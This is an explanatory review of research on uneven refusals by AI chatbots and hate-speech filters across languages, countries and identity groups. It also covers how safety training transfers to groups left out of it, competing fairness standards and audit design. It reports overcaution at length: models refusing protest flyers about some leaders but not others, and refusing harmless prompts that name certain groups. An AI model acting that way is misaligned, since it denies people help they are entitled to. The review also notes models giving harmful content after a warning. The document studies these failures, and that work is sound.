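German speakers received the most outright refusals and Zulu speakers received the most evasive answers, so which group fared worse depends on whether a test counts evasions.

Much of the material here was not harmful, so a high refusal rate often indicates over-refusal rather than better protection. This can be consistent with the finding that models refuse too little in languages with scarce text, because a model can be too cautious with a Zulu speaker's political question and still be too helpful with a dangerous request in the same language.

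Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models respond cautiously in Zulu because their training data contains little of it. Poor command of the language is another possible reason, since the study counts irrelevant responses and requests for clarification as soft moderation, and a model may produce these because it has misunderstood the question.

The soft moderation figures also include answers that most people would welcome. When a user stated that gay people were a burden on society, Gemini disagreed and said that everyone deserved respect. The researchers counted this as soft moderation because it did not go along with the user. Their own classifier labeled 53.92% of responses as soft moderation, while the two commercial models they used as judges labeled about 16%. The rates in the table combine all three, and a different combination would give different rates.

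The language of a question can also change the content of the answer without causing a refusal. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study published in Nature in May 2026. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. A test that measured only refusals would have missed this difference. The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced.

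### Why languages are hard to compare

A translated request may be easier or harder to recognize as harmful than the original. A slur often has no equivalent in another language, so the translator must choose a milder insult, a harsher one or the original word. If the model then refuses less often, the cause may be the translation rather than the language. MiJaBench avoided this problem by using texts written in each language, but this means comparing different sentences.

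Even an accurately translated prompt can fail to test whether a model refuses. One prompt in the international exercise concerned copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse. Machine translation into Cantonese also kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy correction. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and literary references to each culture instead of translating them literally.

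The annotators found that models avoided direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem impolite. So a judge that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss more refusals in those languages.

Language models used as judges have related problems. The table shows how often the judge model disagreed with the human annotators in the six languages where they disagreed most.

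| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Most often, a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the gaps between English and the other languages, so a test that relied on this judge alone could have shown a false gap or hidden a real one. Vij and colleagues avoided this by basing their safety results on the human labels. But most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

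The annotators added a "not applicable" label for responses that fit no other category. For example, when asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's parent, one model switched between Telugu and English and began describing the life of an American film star. Such an answer reveals nothing private, but counting it as successful protection would give the model credit for poor Telugu.

The same network of institutes later tested AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, in English and eight other languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the network used two judge models instead of one and translated the judges' instructions into each language. Human annotators still checked the judges' decisions.

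### The user's location

Lipphardt and colleagues also sent their questions through internet connections in 12 countries. Models refused or gave evasive answers most often in Russia, at 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI and Google did not offer their models there, which left only DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2. Russia's results therefore included the model with the highest overall rate in the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku (38.37%), but excluded the one with the lowest, GPT-4.1 (20.62%). This could raise Russia's average even if each model treated Russian users like everyone else.

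A comparison within one model is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded more than 50% of questions and statements about German politics when they came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. Google may apply different rules by country, but the questions and statements may also have differed between countries, because half of them were selected at random. The researchers also wanted to repeat each question but did not.

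### Criticizing different governments

The most detailed study of countries is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The study varied the government that the request was about and kept the user's location and language fixed. In March 2026, researchers tested ten models from six companies, sending every request in English from an internet address in Australia, with the cloud providers' optional safety filters turned off.

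The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each place had four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. The researchers sent every model seven requests about each target, five times each. Technical failures reduced the planned 14,000 responses to 13,524.

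Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
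| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models refused the other requests at similar rates for both sets of places, so an audit that used only one type of request could easily have missed the gap. They refused to give a yes-or-no opinion of a government or leader 41% of the time for both sets. They refused requests to justify or satirize violence against the authorities 94% of the time for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones.

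Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers criticizing Donald Trump and all five criticizing King Charles. It refused all five about Xi Jinping and every one about the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince. When it refused a flyer about Turkey's president, it cited a rule against targeting any political figure from any country, but it did not apply that rule to Trump or Charles.

The Oversight Board considers political criticism protected speech, so by its standard these are over-refusals. They affect people outside the countries concerned. A Thai exile in Australia, for example, may get less help with a protest flyer than an American neighbor.

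The Board could not determine the cause. Models may have learned restrictions from their training data, or developers may have trained them to avoid certain subjects. Many refusals mentioned the danger to protesters, which is a real concern in some of these countries. However, a chatbot's explanation is weak evidence of why it refused.

Refusal rates also don't fully match speech laws. Taiwan is one of the permissive places, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Turkey is one of the restrictive places, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested about its president. Models may be reacting to how contentious a place's politics are, or to particular leaders, as much as to its laws. Ten places are too few to separate these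 explanations, however many responses the study collected for each.

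## Does training on some groups protect the others?

In the few experiments that have tested this, safety training on some groups also improved protection for groups left out. The benefit ranged from nearly complete to almost none, and the clearest result on refusals may be partly because the model learned to refuse more requests of all kinds.

To find out whether training on some groups protects others, researchers have to train a model further and measure the effect, because a finished model's refusal rates don't show what produced them. Suppose a model refuses 90% of abusive requests about Muslims and 50% of those about Sikhs. Its developer may have trained it only on examples about Muslims, in which case the 50% is protection that carried over. Or the developer may have included a few examples about Sikhs, and the 50% came entirely from those. The refusal rates are the same in both cases,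 but adding more examples about Muslims would help Sikhs only in the first.

### Leaving one group out

A full held-out-group experiment has four steps:

1. Measure how often the model refuses harmful requests about each group.
2. Remove every example about one group from the new training data.
3. Train one copy of the model on what remains and a second copy on all the data.
4. Test both copies on harmful requests about the group left out, and on harmless ones to check for over-refusal.

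The result can be expressed as a share of the benefit that direct training would have brought:

transfer = (*w* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Here *b* is the refusal rate for the left-out group before training, *w* is its rate after training without that group, and *a* is its rate after training on all groups. A value of 1 means the group gained as much as if the developer had included it, and 0 means it gained nothing. A negative value means the training left the group less protected than before.

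The training itself is often preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same request. For safety training, the preferred answer is usually a refusal and the rejected one contains the harmful content. A common version, direct preference optimization, compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training:

*d* = log(*R* / *R*₀) − log(*H* / *H*₀)

loss = −log σ(β*d*)

*R* and *H* are the probabilities that the model gives to the refusal and the harmful answer, and *R*₀ and *H*₀ are the frozen copy's probabilities for the same answers. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. Lowering the loss during training shifts probability from the harmful answer to the refusal. The formula doesn't refer to any group, so the model can lower the loss by learning about harm in general or about the particular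 groups in the pairs.

### The Native American test

Brito and colleagues followed part of this design in an experiment that left Native Americans out of the training data. They used a Llama model with about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each training pair contained a refusal by Google's Gemini as the preferred answer and one of the model's own harmful responses as the rejected answer. After training, the share of safe responses to about 2,000 harmful prompts about Native Americans rose from 32% to 73%.

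With so many prompts, sampling error is only about 2 points, so the improvement is real for this model and this test. It is strong evidence against the idea that safety training protects only the groups it names. But Brito and colleagues don't report results for a copy trained on all groups, so we don't know what share of the gain from full training transferred. The share would be about 95% if that copy reached 75%, but about 65% if it reached 95%.

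The model was also Meta's instruction-tuned release, which had already had some safety training. Meta may have included examples about Native Americans, so the new training may have strengthened existing protection. It is also unclear whether the new training data still included MiJaBench's Portuguese prompts about Indigenous Brazilians, a similar group.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognize the style of the attacks, which was the same for every group. In a second experiment, the researchers left one evasion technique out of training, rather than one group. Safe responses to that technique rose from 6% to 39%, so the model had learned more than the wording of particular attacks, though most attacks using the omitted technique still succeeded.

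The experiment covered one left-out group and one small model. It also included no harmless prompts, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge. This is a more serious limit, because without them the experiment could not measure how much of the improvement came with over-refusal.

### What safety data can teach by accident

Over-refusal is a realistic worry because it has happened with a dataset used to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which paid workers compared pairs of chatbot answers. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the half about harmful requests, and "old", "young" and "American" in the half about ordinary help.

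The researchers then trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training, so they could attribute any refusals to the dataset. They trained one copy of each model on the full dataset and another after removing every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms. The table shows refusals on XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar. Copies trained only on the helpful half refused less than 1.5% of either kind of prompt.

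| Model | Harmful refused, full data | Harmful refused, identity terms removed | Harmless refused, full data | Harmless refused, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 61.2% | 49.2% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2% | 39.3% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 62.5% | 59.3% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Most of the refusals persisted without any prompt that named an identity, so the models had learned something broader than a list of groups. But XSTest covers many harms besides abuse of groups, so this is only indirect evidence about protection from hate.

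The models also learned to associate particular groups with refusal. In a separate test on harmless prompts, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of those containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but only 20% of those containing "older". Removing the identity terms from the training data lowered refusals for almost every term. Training on one dataset can therefore produce both a general tendency to refuse and a tendency tied to particular groups.

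Some of these refusals were only expressions of confusion, because Chehbouni and colleagues counted any answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", including "I'm so sorry I don't understand". They also read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% refused properly or explained the harm, while 44.5% were unhelpful, such as nonsense or a failure to understand, and 43.7% were still harmful.

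Training GPT-2 on the full data raised refusals of harmful prompts by 61 points and of harmless prompts by 34. Brito and colleagues used cleaner examples, so their model may have done much better, but a 41-point rise in safe responses to harmful prompts isn't enough to show that it did.

### A held-out test with harmless controls

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control, though in a different kind of system. The model takes a photograph and a phrase such as "the police officer" and highlights the matching part of the picture. The original version always had to highlight something, even for "the criminal" or "the Muslim", although nobody can tell from appearance whether a person is either. The researchers trained it to decline such phrases and tested it on 4,317 real photographs.

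| Phrases | Number of phrases | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Identity phrases used in training | 5 | 99.7% |
| Identity phrases left out, from the study's benchmark | 3 | 62.0% |
| Identity phrases left out, from outside the benchmark | 8 | 12.5% |
| Harmless phrases, such as "the child" | 18 | 1.2% |

The model's refusals carried over well to some new phrases and hardly at all to others, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. Of the eight phrases in the third row, it refused only "the disabled person". The other seven, such as "the immigrant" and "the Mexican", concerned nationality or migration. With so few phrases, one can change a percentage a lot, but complete failure on seven related phrases is unlikely to be due to chance.

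The model's refusal scores did partly separate the eight identity phrases from harmless ones. When Azizi and colleagues compared the two sets, the identity phrase scored higher about 87% of the time, but the scores were still too low to trigger a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto, a different team, found a similar pattern in languages with little text on the web, where models could often detect harm without refusing.

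More varied training seems to help. Another experiment left whole categories of phrase out of training. When the omitted categories included nationality, politics and health, the model ranked unfamiliar sensitive phrases above harmless ones 97.7% of the time, matching its performance on the categories it had trained on. When they included religion, migration and social class, the figure was 89.7%, based on a single training run. These figures measure only ranking, so the model might still have refused few of the phrases at its normal threshold.

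### Filters trained on one group or many

Hate-speech filters give more evidence of transfer. Their training data can be very uneven. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HateXplain, a widely used collection of social media posts, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples and the ten least frequent for 2.7%.

They generated a balanced set of about 67,000 examples covering 34 groups, roughly 2,000 for each. They then took 12 groups for which a small Qwen model detected hate poorly, and compared training on only the 2,000 examples about that group with training on the whole set. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses hate or flags harmless text.

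| Target group | Before training | That group only | All 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Physically disabled people | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Both remedies included about the same number of examples about the group, so the further improvement came from examples about other groups. The second remedy used over 30 times as much data, so this doesn't show that variety is better than quantity. The untrained model also performed so poorly that some of the extra examples may have helped only by teaching it the task.

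A comparison with equal amounts of data is more revealing. Zhang and colleagues trained another model, DeBERTa-v3, on 2,000 examples about a single group and got an average F1 of 70.8 across four test collections. With 2,000 examples spread over all 34 groups, the average was 72.6. (The paper's text gives 68.9 and 69.3 for the same comparison, an even smaller difference.) On average, training on one group was almost as good as training on all of them, as we would expect if the model had learned a general concept of hate. However, these averages could hide poor results for some groups.

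The paper also reports a statistically significant gain of 10.2 points from wider group coverage. That figure equals the difference between the table's results for one group with 2,000 examples and for 34 groups with 10,000, so it seems to combine the effects of wider coverage and more examples.

### When a fix makes other groups worse off

Trying to reduce one kind of bias can also make others worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods for reducing stereotypes to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession one at a time. The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. The scores for the other three kinds of bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks.

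The score combines two measurements:

score = *L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

*L* is how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. *S* is how often it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, and the ideal is 50%. If *S* stays at 50 while *L* falls from 90 to 80, the score drops by 10 points even though the model has become no more prejudiced. Some of the reported damage may therefore be a loss of general ability. The religion test also had only 78 examples.

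By contrast, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found that reducing gender and racial stereotypes in three small, older models also improved their scores for nationality, religion, social class and physical appearance. Neither study measured refusals, and most of the methods were unlike ordinary safety training. Together they show that a developer can't assume a fix will help other groups, or even leave them unaffected.

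### Do larger models have wider gaps?

Brito and colleagues claim that larger models protect groups less evenly because their extra capacity goes mainly to protecting prominent groups. Their clearest example is Qwen 3. The table gives the standard deviation between groups, which measures how far the groups' rates typically lie from the average.

| Model | Average share of safe responses | Standard deviation between groups | Standard deviation ÷ average |
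|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2% | 0.4 points | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 6.2 points | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 5.9 points | 0.16 |

The smaller Qwen model gave almost no safe responses about any group, so its rates could not differ much between groups. With about 2,000 prompts per group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that small models look fair largely because they fail for every group.

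But the limited room for variation at low rates doesn't explain the whole increase in the standard deviation. If every group's rate had risen eightfold, as the average did, the standard deviation would have reached about 3.2 points, roughly half the reported value. The rest may be a real difference in how the larger model treats groups, or it may arise because MiJaBench's texts aren't matched across groups. A model that gets slightly better at spotting disguised abuse will first refuse the most openly hateful texts.

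Size clearly isn't decisive, since the small Llama model gave more than twice as many safe responses as the large Qwen model, with about the same standard deviation. Comparisons within the Llama family are hard to interpret because the four models come from three releases, and Meta may have changed the training between them.

Al Hasan and Biswas report the reverse, that smaller and regional models often have larger differences between groups. Their example is Airavata, which produced harmful content for 4.2% of hateful ToxiGen prompts overall. The 7B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 did so for 0.01% or less, which is too close to zero to leave much room for a gap between groups. The two studies may therefore agree more than they seem to, since the weakest models in MiJaBench and the strongest models tested on ToxiGen both have little room for gaps.

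Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal behaviour is stable within model families, which would make a developer's training methods more important than model size. Their statistical tests don't confirm this (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), and their results include a large exception. Over-refusal on ToxiGen was 6.6% for Llama-2-7B, 17.1% for Llama-3-8B and 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, but they mention only the first and last of these in the text. Such large differences between models of similar size suggest that training matters a great deal, but not that refusal behaviour is stable within a family.

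### From one language to another

Protection might also carry over between languages. Brito and colleagues suggest that MiJaBench's gaps are smaller in Portuguese because developers do most safety training in English, and the training's emphasis on certain groups carries over to Portuguese less strongly. This is plausible, but comparing finished models can't confirm it. A direct test would measure a model's refusals in Portuguese before and after training it on additional safety examples in English only.

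### How to separate the two hypotheses

If models learn a general concept of harm, transfer should be close to 1 whichever group the researchers leave out, and refusals of harmless requests should hardly change. If protections are specific to groups, transfer should be close to 0. *The Selective Safety Trap*, another version of the MiJaBench paper, concludes that models rely on "selective memorization rather than universal principles". That is hard to reconcile with the Native American result or with the filter that learned almost as much from one group as from 34. But a purely general concept doesn't explain why the image model failed on nationality, or why GPT-2 refused harmless prompts about some groups far more than others. The evidence best fits a mixture of the two, in which protection spreads most easily to cases that resemble the training examples.

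A decisive experiment would start from a model with no earlier safety training and train several versions on the same number of examples, each leaving out a different group or several related groups. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) tests filters in a similar way, leaving out Muslims and White people in one test and women and Black people in another. The mix of harmful and harmless texts should also be the same for every group. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) fixed the hateful share at 30% for its comparisons between groups.

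The test requests should include both matched templates and abuse specific to the left-out group, because a model with a general concept of harm may still miss an old libel if its training covered too little of the group's history. Training on examples of the libel might help, but more training on generic insults would not.

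## Which differences in refusal are unfair

An audit can show that a model refuses requests about one group more often than another. Calling that difference unfair requires a standard, and people disagree about which one to use. Some want identical treatment, so that changing the group in a request never changes the response. Others want stronger protection for groups that would suffer more harm. An auditor could also require equal error rates, or a minimum level of protection for everyone.

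### Identical treatment

The argument for identical treatment is that nobody should be treated worse because of race, sex or religion. Rozado found that OpenAI's 2023 filter scored the same insults differently depending on which group they targeted. He calls such unequal treatment a slippery slope and in most cases "deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies". A company that protects some groups more than others also has to rank them, and its users may not accept the ranking.

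Khorramrouz and Levy also want safeguards to judge a request by its content and intent, not by the group it names. They add the practical reason that weak protection for one group can endanger others, as their indirect attack on Llama showed.

Developers have sometimes written this standard into their rules. Anthropic's 2024 instructions for Claude 3, quoted in Willison (2024), ruled out stereotyping, including negative stereotypes of majority groups. OpenAI's Model Spec has the model refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps.

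The standard is also easy to test. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a filter that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Their test requires that

| *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*) | ≤ ε

for every pair, where *f* is the filter's score, *x* and *x′* are the two versions of the text, and ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept.

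The idea comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, but their definition concerns decisions about people, such as loans or insurance. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a′</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

*Ŷ* is the decision, *A* is the person's group and *X* is what else is known about the person. The arrow means setting the group to *a* or *a′* and letting everything that depends on it change too. In one of the paper's examples, drivers of a certain race are more likely to own red cars but no more likely to have accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars treats those drivers unfairly, even if it never looks at race. A counterfactual swap changes only a word in the prompt, so it would miss a model that reacts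 to a neighbourhood or a style of dress associated with the group.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to giving every group the same overall rate of favorable decisions. That would be a bad rule for refusals of real users' requests, because if more of the requests about a group are abusive, more of them should be refused. Auditors can avoid this problem by sending the same requests about every group.

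Requiring identical treatment has other weaknesses. A model that fulfils every harmful request would pass. A strict version would also count trivial differences as unfair, such as Khorramrouz and Levy's finding that refusals were longer on average when the target was men. The auditor must also first decide which alternatives to compare, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out. For example, few people would expect the same answer after swapping an ethnic group for a terrorist organisation.

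Replacing one group's name with another's may change what a text means, even when the groups are comparable. Garg and colleagues note that "gay" is often an insult in online forums, while "straight" is not. They warn that requiring equal scores in such cases can hurt the more vulnerable group, and they concentrate on harmless comments, where the two versions are more likely to deserve the same score.

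### More protection where the harm is greater

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) makes the strongest argument for unequal protection. In one of its examples, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and someone asks which of them could not understand the discussion. Nothing supports choosing either man, but choosing the man in the wheelchair does more harm because it repeats a stereotype that disabled people already face. Treating the two answers alike would ignore the history of that stereotype.

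A simple calculation shows what this could mean for refusals. Let *p* be the chance that someone will use the answer to hurt people, *H* the harm if they do, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Refusing is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If answering a request that is misused does as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, the system should refuse when the chance of misuse is above 50%. If the same material would do nine times as much harm to another group, the system should refuse when the chance is above 10%. An unmistakable threat is almost certain to be misuse, so the system should refuse in both cases. The groups' different vulnerability therefore matters mainly for ambiguous requests.

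Comedians and their critics make a similar distinction between "punching up", or mocking people with more power, and "punching down", or mocking people with less. Kim and colleagues found that models generally refused more of the jokes that punched down. But they object that extra caution about marginalized groups can stereotype them as weak and block harmless jokes, while extra suspicion of privileged speakers treats their identity as evidence of bad intent. In another experiment, models judged jokes about Chinese people malicious 73.1% of the time when a White person told them to a Black person and 44.3% when the roles were reversed, although neither person was the target of the joke.

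Kim and colleagues want models to refuse malicious jokes in both directions and to write benign ones. But they don't want models to treat groups identically when interpreting a joke, because its meaning depends on who tells it to whom. These positions are compatible when a request is openly malicious, but harder to combine when the model has to judge from the speaker and the target whether a joke is malicious.

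A ranking of groups by vulnerability also depends on place. Christians are a majority in Brazil and a minority in Pakistan, and a chatbot may have no information about where its answer will be used. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is itself unfair discrimination.

It is unclear how well models could apply this standard. Wang and colleagues gave ten models multiple-choice questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups. Two models that scored nearly perfectly on existing fairness tests rarely scored above 75% on these. Prompts that encouraged models to distinguish between groups also led them to do so where the answer key did not.

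Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had models decide whether group membership should matter before answering. This gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, but the score covers only questions where the answer key calls for distinguishing between groups. Some of the key's answers, such as support for affirmative action, are disputed.

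GPT-4o often chose equal treatment in Wang and colleagues' tests but refused jokes unequally in the joke study, so a model's answers about fairness are a poor guide to its refusals.

### Equal error rates

A system can fail a group by helping people abuse its members (harmful compliance) or by refusing harmless requests about them (over-refusal). The equal error rates standard requires each failure to occur at the same rate for every group. Unlike identical treatment, this standard allows different responses to the same words when they are harmful for one group and harmless for another.

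People have to judge which requests are harmful, so error rates are only as reliable as their labels. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar problem with arrest records, which partly reflect where the police were looking. If reviewers don't recognize a coded insult about a small community, they will label it harmless, and a system that repeats it will appear to have made no error.

Groups can have equal refusal rates and still all be poorly protected. A developer could close a gap by weakening protection for the better-protected group, which would help nobody. Auditors should also separate missed threats from missed insults, because a combined rate gives them equal weight.

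### A minimum for every group

Requiring a minimum level of protection for every group avoids levelling down. For example, an auditor might require harmful compliance to stay below 5% for every group and accept any gaps below that. Llama-3.1-8B would pass easily on ToxiGen, despite the fivefold difference between its rates for women and Muslims. Qwen3-32B would fail for every group on MiJaBench.

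Wang and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should be arranged "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". This principle supports judging a system by its worst-protected group, but an auditor must still decide how much protection is enough. The minimum level of protection also needs a limit on over-refusal, because otherwise a developer could meet it by refusing to discuss a group at all.

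### One system, four verdicts

The hypothetical system below received the same 300 requests about each of three groups: 100 threats, 100 jokes based on stereotypes and 100 ordinary questions. Reviewers judged all the jokes harmful for group A, half for group B and none for group C. The system refused half of the jokes regardless of these judgments, and it fulfilled every request it did not refuse.

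| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats refused | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Jokes refused | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary questions refused | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Harmful compliance rate** | **26%** | **18%** | **2%** |
| **Over-refusal rate** | **2%** | **18%** | **26%** |

If the system refused the same requests each time, it passes the test of identical treatment. It fails the test of equal error rates because both rates differ by 24 points between groups. It also fails to give group A extra protection from jokes that would harm that group more. It would meet a requirement to refuse at least 95% of threats, but would exceed a 5% limit on overall harmful compliance.

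Suppose the developer retrains the system to refuse 98% of the jokes judged harmful and 2% of the others. Both error rates fall to 2% for every group. But the system now refuses 98% of jokes about group A and 2% of the same jokes about group C, so it fails the test of identical treatment, which it previously passed, by 96 percentage points.

The verdict also depends on how the reviewers judged the jokes. If they had judged every joke harmless, the original system would have had the same error rates for all three groups. People who disagree about which jokes are harmful will therefore disagree about the error rates.

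### Facebook's protected categories

Facebook's former rules for human moderators show how formally equal rules can produce results many people find perverse. For the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin and Grassegger (2017) examined Facebook's internal training documents in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*. According to one training slide, the rules protected white men but not female drivers or black children.

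Facebook's rules protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on a list. The list included race and sex but not age, so the rules protected "white men" but not "black children." For the same reason, Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims but removed a Black activist's post calling all white people racist.

Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that this colour-blind approach would "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, defended the aim of applying consistent standards worldwide but conceded that the results were not always perfect.

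The result on the slide had less to do with colour-blindness than Citron's criticism suggests. Black men had the same protection as white men, and white children had as little as black children. Adding an unlisted trait removed the protection that race gave. A supporter of identical treatment could also object to that, since an attack on black children is an attack on black people. Facebook could have fixed the problem by adding age to the list, without ranking any races. An audit that changed only the race would have missed it.

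A minimum level of protection can be so low that it leaves a group exposed to most everyday abuse. Facebook had something close to a minimum for migrants, a "quasi-protected" status that protected them from calls for violence and dehumanizing generalizations, but not from calls to exclude them. Moderators had to delete one insult when it was used as a noun but could leave it up when it was used as an adjective.

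### Where the standards agree

None of the four standards gives a reason to refuse requests for credible threats or nonconsensual sexualized images of real people for one target and comply for another. People used Grok to undress women in images far more often than men. That may justify spending more on detecting attacks on women, but such images also harm men, so a model should refuse to make them regardless of the target's gender.

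They also agree about many harmless requests. In the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump objected to a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. Such images are ordinarily harmless whichever group they celebrate, so concern for more vulnerable groups is no reason to refuse them.

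Nearly everyone also accepts some unequal treatment. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) forbids all romantic or sexual content involving minors, and few people would call it unfair that changing an adult to a child in a request changes the answer.

The standards give different answers on jokes and stereotypes, where the harm depends more on context. Political groups are even harder to judge. Rozado includes political affiliation among the characteristics that should not normally affect treatment. But people at least partly choose their politics, and a ban on demeaning a political movement could block ordinary criticism of it. Facebook's rules let users say Nazis should be sent to concentration camps, because the company classed Nazis as a hate group.

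### What evidence about harm could settle

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could study how often people use AI-written jokes or stereotypes about each group to harass someone, how much distress this causes and whether threats or violence follow. The case for unequal protection would be much weaker if the same joke did similar damage whichever group it targeted, and stronger if abuse of one group often led to violence.

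It also matters whether a refusal prevents harm, since someone who can get the same joke from another chatbot in a minute may do just as much. Refusing has downsides too, including for members of the group who want to joke about themselves or write about their own lives. Visible double standards may also cause resentment, possibly against the group they are meant to protect.

Studies of refusals provide little of this evidence. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how the severity of harm varies by target. Kim and colleagues measured models' predictions of how listeners would react to jokes, and real reactions may differ. Better evidence would not resolve Rozado's objection, which is partly about principle.

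### What an audit should measure

An auditor can produce useful results without choosing a single standard. The audit should report rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal for each group, separating requests that are harmful whoever the target is, harmless for everyone, or disputed. In the first two categories, a large gap between groups fails all four standards because at least one group must have a high error rate. A model that protects every group equally poorly could pass the tests of identical treatment and equal error rates, so the audit should also require a minimum level of protection.

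For disputed requests, the audit should report how refusals change when only the demographic group is swapped, and whether the developer's written policy calls for the difference. Checking the policy requires access to it. For federal purchases, Trump's order directs officials to let vendors show their ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

Reviewers should label each group's version of a disputed request separately, and the auditor should publish the labels so that readers who disagree can recalculate the error rates. The auditor should also set the acceptable gap and the minimum level of protection before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor could easily choose whichever standard gives the preferred verdict.

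## How red teams try to cover every group

An audit can compare groups only on the requests it includes. Developers use red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system break its rules, to find failures that nobody thought to include. Testers who choose their own targets tend to miss whole groups, so some teams assign targets at random, invite the public to take part, or have software search through combinations, though each of these methods still leaves gaps.

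### Why free exploration leaves blind spots

Testers in open-ended red teaming often repeat similar attacks, even though the aim is to find unexpected failures. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) explain in *STAR* that testers drift towards harms they already know or can easily produce, especially if the organizers reward obvious failures. Adding more testers may only produce more of the same attacks.

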